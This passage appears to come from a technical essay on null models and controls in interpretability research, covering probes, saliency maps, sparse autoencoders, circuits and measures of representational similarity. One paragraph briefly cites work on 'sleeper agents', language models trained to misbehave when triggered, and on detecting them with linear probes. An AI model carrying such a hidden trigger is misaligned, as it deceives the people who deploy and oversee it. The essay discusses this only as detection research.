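H(z) is the uncertainty about z beforehand, and CE is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the probe gave to the right answer) on new data. A better probe has a lower CE, which gives a tighter bound. On this view, weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse.

A probe can get most answers right even when this bound on information is zero. One of Zhang and colleagues' probes got 66 per cent of the answers right, but its cross-entropy was 1.307, higher than the H(z) of 1.267. Its probabilities were worse, on average, than using how often each letter is correct as the prediction, so the bound was zero.

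Taken alone, mutual information isn't much use for crediting a network with having learned something. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a word's tag than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare the activations with a simplified version of them, which they get by applying a control function c:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

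For example, c could replace a word's activations with a single vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain is then the information that context adds beyond the word itself, and shuffling tags among occurrences of the same word tests whether context adds any. Belinkov reports that Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz later found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

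Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how hard a property is to extract, as well as how accurately a probe can extract it. In their setup, two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. The description length is the number of bits this takes. In one scheme, both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. Sending a tag takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, but about 5.5 bits if it is one of 45 equally likely tags.

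Memorising produces a long description by this measure. In the control task, each new word has an unpredictable tag, which the sender must transmit in full when the word first appears. A rule that holds for all words needs only a few examples, after which the tags of new words take few bits to send. Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different description lengths. The measure still depends on the choice of probe and data set, as Belinkov points out, and a simple shortcut also gives a short description. If a word's position in the sentence predicts its tag, a short description may reflect position alone.

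### Controls that match position

Control tasks are harder to design when the property belongs to a whole sentence or a reasoning step, because there are no recurring word types to label. A researcher has to find something else, often position, that recurs in both training and test data and could stand in for the property.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) let a model reason step by step on 25 reasoning tasks. They copied its activations at one token into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and called the copied state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. They used a linear probe to predict from a state's activations whether it was recovering. But states from early in the chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position in the chain.

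They therefore used two controls. The origin control gives each position one fixed random label, which all the states at that position share, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so every position keeps its real success rate. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, and chance is 0.5.

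| Mean over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can identify positions well enough to learn arbitrary labels for them. The within-position control shows that a probe using only the positions' real success rates would score just slightly above chance, so position explains little of the real score. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

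These controls are much more informative than shuffling all the labels freely, but they don't hold the question fixed. If most states from some easy questions recover the answer, a probe that detects easy questions will also beat the within-position control. Mehrafarin and Konstas always test on questions the probe hasn't trained on, so memorising particular questions can't help it, but signs that a question is easy may carry over to new ones.

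Labels within a sequence also depend on each other, and shuffling them one at a time destroys this dependence. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) preserves it by shuffling whole trajectories. One task is to track how deeply nested the brackets are at each point in a string. If the depths along one string run 1, 2, 1, 0, the control gives that whole series to another string. The real probes reached an accuracy of 1.000, while the average control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432 over ten shuffles and three training runs. Guessing from position alone gets 0.2423, and picking one of the 11 depths at random would get only 0.09.

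The control gives 0.2423 for the same reason that ordinary shuffled labels give the base rate. That is the right base rate for data with this structure, but the control doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

A large gap over shuffled labels also doesn't rule out shortcuts that the shuffle breaks. In another experiment, Jiang probed for the type of bracket that was still open at certain points. The current symbol and the position didn't help to predict this, but a classifier given only the number of each symbol so far scored 0.755. Jiang therefore built a new test set in which examples with different answers had matching counts, so that the counts alone scored exactly 0.500. On this set, a probe on the third layer of a transformer trained to track bracket types still scored 0.961, compared with 0.543 for a transformer trained only on depth. This is much better evidence of what the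 network knows than a large gap over shuffled labels.

### Readable but unused

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the activations contain the information, which the network may never use. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some property, so learning it would not have helped the network on its task. Probes could still sometimes read the property from the activations.

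Researchers often test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by deleting the direction in the activations that the probe relies on and checking whether the network performs worse. Jiang shows that this may remove very little of the information. Suppose a network stores the same yes/no fact y in two places, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the fact from the second place. In small trained networks, new probes did recover the original accuracy after such deletions, for instance reaching 0.988 when the original was 0.987. A network that performs as well as before may therefore be using the remaining copy.

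Jiang instead removed directions one at a time until no linear probe could do better than chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On two tasks where removing a single direction had reduced the network's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9 per cent, this procedure reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten cases. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent.

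So the deleted directions clearly matter to these networks, but it is less certain that the networks failed because they lost the information. In one of the nine cases, a new probe could still read the answer with 86 per cent accuracy after the deletions, although the network had lost almost all its accuracy above chance. By Jiang's own standard, that case doesn't test whether the network needs the information, because the information was still there.

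For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, a probe only has to give a reliable signal, whether or not the network uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given a trigger, in which simple linear probes detected the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99. But the signal must stay reliable on new inputs, where a probe that has learned a shortcut may fail without warning.

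## What do interpretability methods find in random networks?

The random-network baseline keeps the data and randomises some or all of the network's weights. If a method finds as much in the random network as in the trained one, its findings don't depend on what the network learned.

There are several versions, and each tests a different claim.

| What is random | What it suggests if the trained network scores higher |
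|---|---|
| All weights | Training helped somewhere in the network |
| All weights except the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) | The layers after the embeddings learned something useful |
| The weights of one block of layers | That block's learned weights matter |
| The orientation of the activations, which the researcher rotates | Single neurons mean more than arbitrary directions |
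| The training labels, before training starts | Learning the real labels matters |

A rotation hardly affects a linear probe, which can simply rotate with the activations, so that version suits methods that interpret single neurons.

### Saliency maps that don't need the model

A saliency map marks the pixels that seem to matter most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the answer's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network in much the same way but discards negative values at each step.

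Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised a classifier's weights block by block, from the output back to the input, and redrew its saliency maps after each of 17 steps. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when no trained weights were left. Guided backpropagation maps therefore can't help anyone find a fault in what the model has learned.

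For two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", the result depended on the test statistic. Both multiply gradients by the input, at least approximately, so their maps are blank wherever the input is zero, whatever the weights. The outline of a bird stayed visible in maps from a partly random network. Such maps still resembled the originals when the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

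Adebayo and colleagues also noticed that some maps look like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model. They explained this for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch of the image but changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the weights are random.

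The second check shuffled the training labels. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, and someone looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the weight check depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check, because its maps looked different from a random network's. Failing the original check is therefore good evidence against a method on the kind of image tested, but not on every kind.

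Passing the weight-randomisation check shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but it doesn't show that the map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomising the weights, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and then coloured pixels at random, would also pass.

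### Probes on random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to probes, comparing each trained network with 100 random ones. Two of its three experiments use BERT, a 2018 language model, and the third uses Pythia-160m, a small open model.

| Property | What is random | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | All weights | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better |
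| Parts of speech (BERT) | All weights | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of places (Pythia) | All weights except the embeddings | Better from the embeddings onwards | Last layers clearly better |

A random BERT does well on sentiment because it still receives the words. For each of 1,000 sentences, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens and gave the average to a linear probe. Suppose, to simplify, that the layers do nothing and word i always has the random vector v_i. If the word makes up a share f_i of the sentence, a probe with weights w computes

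w · (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …) = f₁(w · v₁) + f₂(w · v₂) + …

So every word gets its own score, w · v_i, and the probe can learn a negative score for "dreadful" and a positive one for "superb". BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so the probe can set the scores of up to 768 words independently. The probe on a random BERT is roughly a word-counting classifier, and the experiment found no significant evidence that a linear probe does any better on BERT's trained layers. The trained layers' measured advantage did grow towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a significant one.

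In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. It was scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. R² was about 0.45 with Pythia's embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through random layers. R² for the last trained layers was about 25 standard deviations above that for the random ones.

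The comparison with random layers can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. Layers that copied the embeddings forward unchanged would score 0.45, easily beating 0.38, without computing anything about geography. To support this conclusion, the model would have to beat 0.45. The figure of 25 standard deviations is also a poor guide to the size of the improvement, which the paper describes as slight, because the standard deviation reflects only the small differences between random networks.

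### What does it mean to match a random network?

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if rounding is ignored, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives different inputs different activations. A flexible enough probe could therefore recover any property of a sentence from them, so a random network scoring as well as a trained one does not show that the trained network lacks that property.

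*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns readers not to conclude that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers, so the baseline measures how much the trained network adds.

This seems right, so the baseline suits some claims better than others. Anyone who claims that a model has learned a map of the world should have to show that their result beats the one from a random network. The comparison isn't necessary for someone who only wants to detect toxic messages from a model's activations, because the detector works equally well whether or not it beats the baseline. If a random network does just as well, though, that would suggest trying a classifier that reads the text directly and needs less compute.

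A trained network can even score lower than a random one on some property. Training encourages a network to keep information that helps with its task, and the network may discard the rest, while random layers discard information regardless of the task. A network that scores lower may therefore still have learned a great deal.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It approximates each activation vector x as

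x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where the d's are learned directions, often tens of thousands of them, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given token. The encoder sets the z's, called latents, and the decoder contains the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents.

Nobody can inspect that many latents by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a latent and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active. A latent is rated more "interpretable" when these predictions are more accurate.

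Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept the trained embeddings. The trained network's latents were easier to describe in the smaller models, but in the largest, the automated interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The measure does not always give high scores, since they fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

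The word-counting probe suggests why. As long as "Monday" always has the same vector, random or not, an SAE can find a latent that responds to "Monday" and nothing else. That latent is perfectly easy to describe, and the score doesn't reward a more abstract one. To capture the difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

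H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "Monday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it was lower and did not rise. It was also high in the noise control, however, where the latents don't mean anything, so high entropy suggests abstraction only if the latent is also easy to describe.

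Random layers can preserve sparse structure in their inputs. If the input is a sparse mixture x = Dz, multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few causes are active and only their directions change. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

Other studies have found clearer differences. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the pattern in the smaller Pythia models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because many words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful idea in chess, such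 as a knight fork, need not be rare. They claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything of value in a trained model, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing of value there.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomized part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to test whether an SAE must learn the right directions to score well. In one version, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third version, the encoder's weights are random, which largely fixes when each latent is active.

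The best frozen version scored close to a fully trained SAE on the main metrics, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing tests whether one latent can predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Causal editing swaps latents so that the model's output places Paris in Japan, for example, but still gives French as the language spoken there.

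No single frozen version achieved all of this. The table shows one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing scores 0.50 on sparse probing, so the frozen decoder keeps 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the soft-frozen decoder keeps 72 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the strong performance of these random parts to the size of the dictionary, because among 73,728 latents a few will match almost any concept by luck. The comparison is fair because the researchers pick the best latent from both the trained and frozen SAEs.

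The soft-frozen version can still learn a fair amount. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees from its random start. A true feature will usually be almost at right angles to that start, so a turn of 37 degrees towards the feature brings the direction's cosine with it to about 0.6. The encoder can also learn when each latent should be active, both in this version and in the frozen-decoder one. The high interpretability of soft-frozen latents may therefore reflect real learning. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, so this measure does seem to separate learned patterns of activity from random ones.

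Some of the ties between trained and frozen SAEs in causal editing are uninformative. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the best frozen one 0.509. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance, and probes on it did no better than guessing, yet it still scored 0.485. The tie at 0.72 on layer 12 is much better evidence, because that score is well above 0.5 and so the trained SAE's edits do have an effect.

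Across three layers and two designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the 19 non-significant results are weak evidence that the two perform equally. However, the soft-frozen SAE was never significantly worse than the fully trained one at causal editing.

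Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data point mixed about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43 per cent.

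Those figures overstate the failure, because the SAEs mostly found the most common features, and the most common 8 per cent account for about 55 per cent of all activity in this data set. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the dictionary, but anyone looking for a rare feature would still have little chance of finding it. When all the features were equally common, the three weaker designs recovered almost none of them, yet still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

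With five latents per concept instead of one, the best frozen SAEs still came within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained ones. This addresses an objection that defenders of SAEs could raise, that testing latents one at a time is unfair because they are meant to work in groups. Korznikov and colleagues add that researchers usually label and edit latents individually, so this defence would give up much of what makes SAEs attractive. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and the evidence doesn't support a broader claim.

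### Random circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly does a particular job. To test one, researchers cut the network's other connections, for instance by feeding them values from a different prompt, and check whether the network still does that job. The natural null model is a random circuit from the same trained network.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested four published circuits in this way. One identifies who receives something in a sentence about two people, and another gives a war an end date later than its start date. Both reproduced the full model's behaviour better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits, even when the random circuits had 90 per cent of the network's connections.

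Random circuits this large are easier to beat than they may seem, because they often miss a connection the task needs. If a task needs 50 connections and a random circuit keeps each one with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the published circuits contain important connections, but not that they contain only those. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the dates circuit, and about a fifth from the two-person one, with little effect.

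They also set three stricter tests. A circuit should perform as well as the whole model, removing it should completely eliminate the model's ability, and it should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three. Of the four circuits discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and the dates and two-person circuits passed none.

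A circuit passes these tests when the data don't reject the null hypothesis, so a small data set makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the first two tests miss a bad circuit.

A network can also contain several circuits that are equally good. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and switches its output on if either unit is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does one with only B. Both are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. A researcher can test them further by switching A on while X is off. The real network's output comes on, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit that contains both.

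### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction uses interventions like these to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it as a common language for interpretability research, which needs to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's inner workings.

Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two inputs are equal and then uses the answer. The researcher runs the network on one example, replaces the part of its activations that supposedly holds this answer with the same part from another example, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher finds the relevant part by training an alignment map, usually something like a rotation, that gathers the answer into a few coordinates.

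Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, practically any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output can be produced by some activations. The map can then compute the algorithm's intermediate answer itself and, after the swap, supply activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. A flexible probe that learns the task itself poses much the same problem.

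The experiments also covered networks that can't do the task, which the theorem does not. In the main language experiment, the algorithm tracks the order of two names to decide who receives something. With a complex map, it fitted random Pythia models with 100 per cent accuracy. In the version with 410 million parameters, which starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. The two smallest models never learned the task, and the algorithm fitted them less well after training than before.

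The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the experiments measured accuracy on examples that the map hadn't trained on, so the problem also arises in practice. For an algorithm that copies its first input and then computes the answer in one step, however, every map stayed near 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing yes or no at random. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small.

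A random network is a useful null model here. If a linear map works on the trained model but not on random ones, it reflects something that training produced. A good fit from the eight-layer map is no evidence of that. However, researchers can't use the baseline to decide how complex the map should be. If a network stores an intermediate answer in a non-linear form, a linear map will miss it, and any map flexible enough to recover it may fit random networks just as well.

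## Are two networks as similar as their scores suggest?

Researchers also compare networks with each other and with brains. Measures of representational similarity estimate how alike two networks' activations are when both process the same inputs.

The best-known claim based on such measures comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if some learn from images and others from text. They found that when a vision model places two photographs close together, a language model tends to place their captions close together too, and that this match is stronger in larger models.

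### Two measures of similarity

The fifth number in one network's activations has no counterpart in another network, and the two networks may produce different quantities of numbers. Similarity measures therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of inputs and computes how similar their activations are within each network, after subtracting the average activation. That gives one table of similarities per network, and CKA measures how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1. An equivalent formula is

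CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two networks' centred activations, with one row per input, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each input, the analyst lists the k closest other inputs in each network and computes the share that the two lists have in common. If three of the ten photographs closest to a lighthouse photograph have captions among the ten closest to the lighthouse's caption, that input scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all inputs. It depends on which inputs are closest to each other, not on the exact distances between them.

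Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the neighbour measure because CKA showed only a weak trend.

### Wider networks look more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled which activation was matched to which input in one of the two networks. This breaks the pairing between the networks but leaves each network's set of activations unchanged. The average score after shuffling was above zero, and for CKA it depended on the networks' width (how many numbers they produce per input).

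Suppose one network produces d_x numbers per input and the other d_y, all of them independent noise with a variance of 1. The true covariance between any number in one network and any number in the other is zero, but in a sample of n inputs its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y such covariances, so the expected sum of their squares, the "interaction energy", is

d_x d_y / (n − 1)

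This is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant, and it grows faster with width than the denominator does. For two noise networks of equal width d, chance CKA is about d/(n + d).

For the neighbour measure, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) probability of being among its k neighbours in the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,001, the expected score is 0.01 regardless of width. The table gives chance scores for 1,024 inputs.

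| Width of both networks | Chance CKA | Chance neighbour score (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Chance CKA is usually lower in real networks, because a few directions account for most of the variation in their activations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving chance CKA as √(r_x r_y)/(n − 1), where r_x and r_y are the effective dimensions of the two layers. If a layer's activations vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, its effective dimension is 10, even if the layer outputs 4,096 numbers.

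### The best of many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with ten layers each have 100 layer pairs, and the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 32 layers each, there are 1,024 pairs and the average rises to 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent and picking the highest inflates the result by less than this.

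With 1,024 inputs, this kind of luck adds little to CKA. Another of Shi and colleagues' formulas, for a bias-corrected version of CKA, puts the standard deviation of shuffled scores for one layer pair at about 0.0014, so even 3.2 standard deviations is less than 0.005. The bigger problem is that layers differ in effective dimension, and a deeper network has more layers that might have a high chance level.

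Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to treat layer pairs like voxels and use the max-statistic procedure, which keeps only the highest score from each shuffle. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves some inflation. From the shuffled maxima they take a threshold τ, which unrelated networks exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and compute

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

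where s is the real maximum. If s is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20, while a neighbour score of 0.14 with a threshold of 0.013 only falls to 0.13.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the language model's capability.

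| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (how well one set of activations fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears but agreement about neighbours remains. A version of CKA that concentrates on nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it. That seems fair, since the measure Huh and colleagues relied on most was almost unchanged after calibration, and a correlation of 0.45 is not close to zero.

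### Did calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. The threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of the best layer pair | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance level of that pair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance level of any pair | 0.20 | 0.45 |
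| Calibrated score, with the row above as τ | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The larger model's best layers match better, and their own chance level hasn't changed, but its calibrated score is lower because another layer has a high effective dimension. Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 language models, where calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, either halfway through or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

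I find this objection convincing about the size of the score. The p-values still correctly test whether two networks are related at all, but a threshold that suits this test can be a poor value to subtract when comparing how similar different pairs of networks are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) raised a different objection. CKA is global and uses distances, while the neighbour measure is local and ignores them, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The paper added a measure that is meant to be global but ignores distances. For each model, it connects all n inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the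 overlap generally grew with model capability.

You and colleagues then gave shared links less weight if the two models disagreed about their length. At three increasingly strict settings, the average neighbour score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and the tree score fell by similar proportions. Some fall is inevitable, because at the strictest setting a 1 per cent mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to 37 per cent. The trend with capability also weakened, which is better evidence for their conclusion that models converge on relations at both scales and much less on distances.

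The spanning tree score may mostly reflect local structure, though. The tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these make up about 88 per cent of the links the models share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain why the two measures rank the 204 pairs almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.968). The models also share more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues didn't establish that this overlap grows with model size.

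### How much do neighbours show?

Even the neighbour result may be weaker than it looks. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fall into 32 categories of 32, such as ships or churches, and both networks group the inputs by category but arrange those within each category at random. Each input's ten nearest neighbours then come from its own category in both networks, so the expected score is 10/31, or about 0.32. This is far above the chance level of 0.01, although the networks have only the category grouping in common.

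If the set becomes a thousand times larger with the same 32 categories, the score at k = 10 falls to about 0.0003, but if k also grows a thousandfold, the score stays at about 0.3.

Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. For one vision model and one language model, the score at k = 10 was 0.135 with 1,024 inputs and 0.008 with 15 million. The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1 per cent of the set. For pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, scores fell much less as the set grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories without fine-grained agreement, and that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 cover a wide area.

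Shi and colleagues reply that the score falls at least partly because the set is larger, since an input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million inputs than among 1,024. Both sides accept that a larger set makes the measure stricter. But full convergence would require agreement at every scale, so the low score counts against the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis.

Correcting for chance barely affects this dispute, because even a score of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level for 15 million inputs. Shuffling captions across the whole set is a weak null for fine-grained agreement because it also destroys agreement on broad categories. A better test would shuffle captions only within categories and check whether the real score is still higher than the shuffled scores.

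Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in alignment with language ability levels off in recent models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026) objects on philosophical grounds that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. It calls this the disjunction problem. If a network responds in the same way to dogs and to distant foxes, it may represent "dog" and sometimes make mistakes, or it may represent "dog or distant fox". Two networks could match perfectly without showing which of these they represent.

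### Similar without training

Shuffling the pairing also doesn't control for what networks share before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Random layers preserve much of the structure of their inputs, so two random networks that read the same sentences can easily get a high CKA.

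The paper concludes that learning makes representations differ and that the remaining similarity is not evidence of a common model of reality. The first claim describes the scores correctly, but the second goes too far, because training could replace similarity inherited from the input with a smaller amount of learned similarity, and a single CKA score can't separate the two. This is less of a problem when comparing pictures with captions, because the two networks receive different inputs.

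CKA also can't show that a proposed translation from one network's activations to another's is correct, because it never uses the translation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) notes that randomly rotating the translation can ruin it without changing CKA. In tests on Pythia models, a criterion based on description alone accepted 12 of 20 deliberately wrong cases. A better test changed one model's activations, carried the change to the other model and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected all the wrong cases and accepted the genuine translation in all four settings.

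### Do language models resemble the brain?

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers give both the same text and train a regression to predict brain activity from the model's activations. The regression's accuracy on held-out data is often called a brain score. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues computed brain scores for 43 models on three data sets. GPT2-XL, released in 2019, scored highest and accounted for all the explainable variation in one data set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also works by prediction.

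These results depended on how the researchers divided the data. In one data set, people read short passages, one sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain recordings are autocorrelated, so a regression can predict the activity for sentence 2 fairly well by reproducing the activity for sentences 1 and 3.

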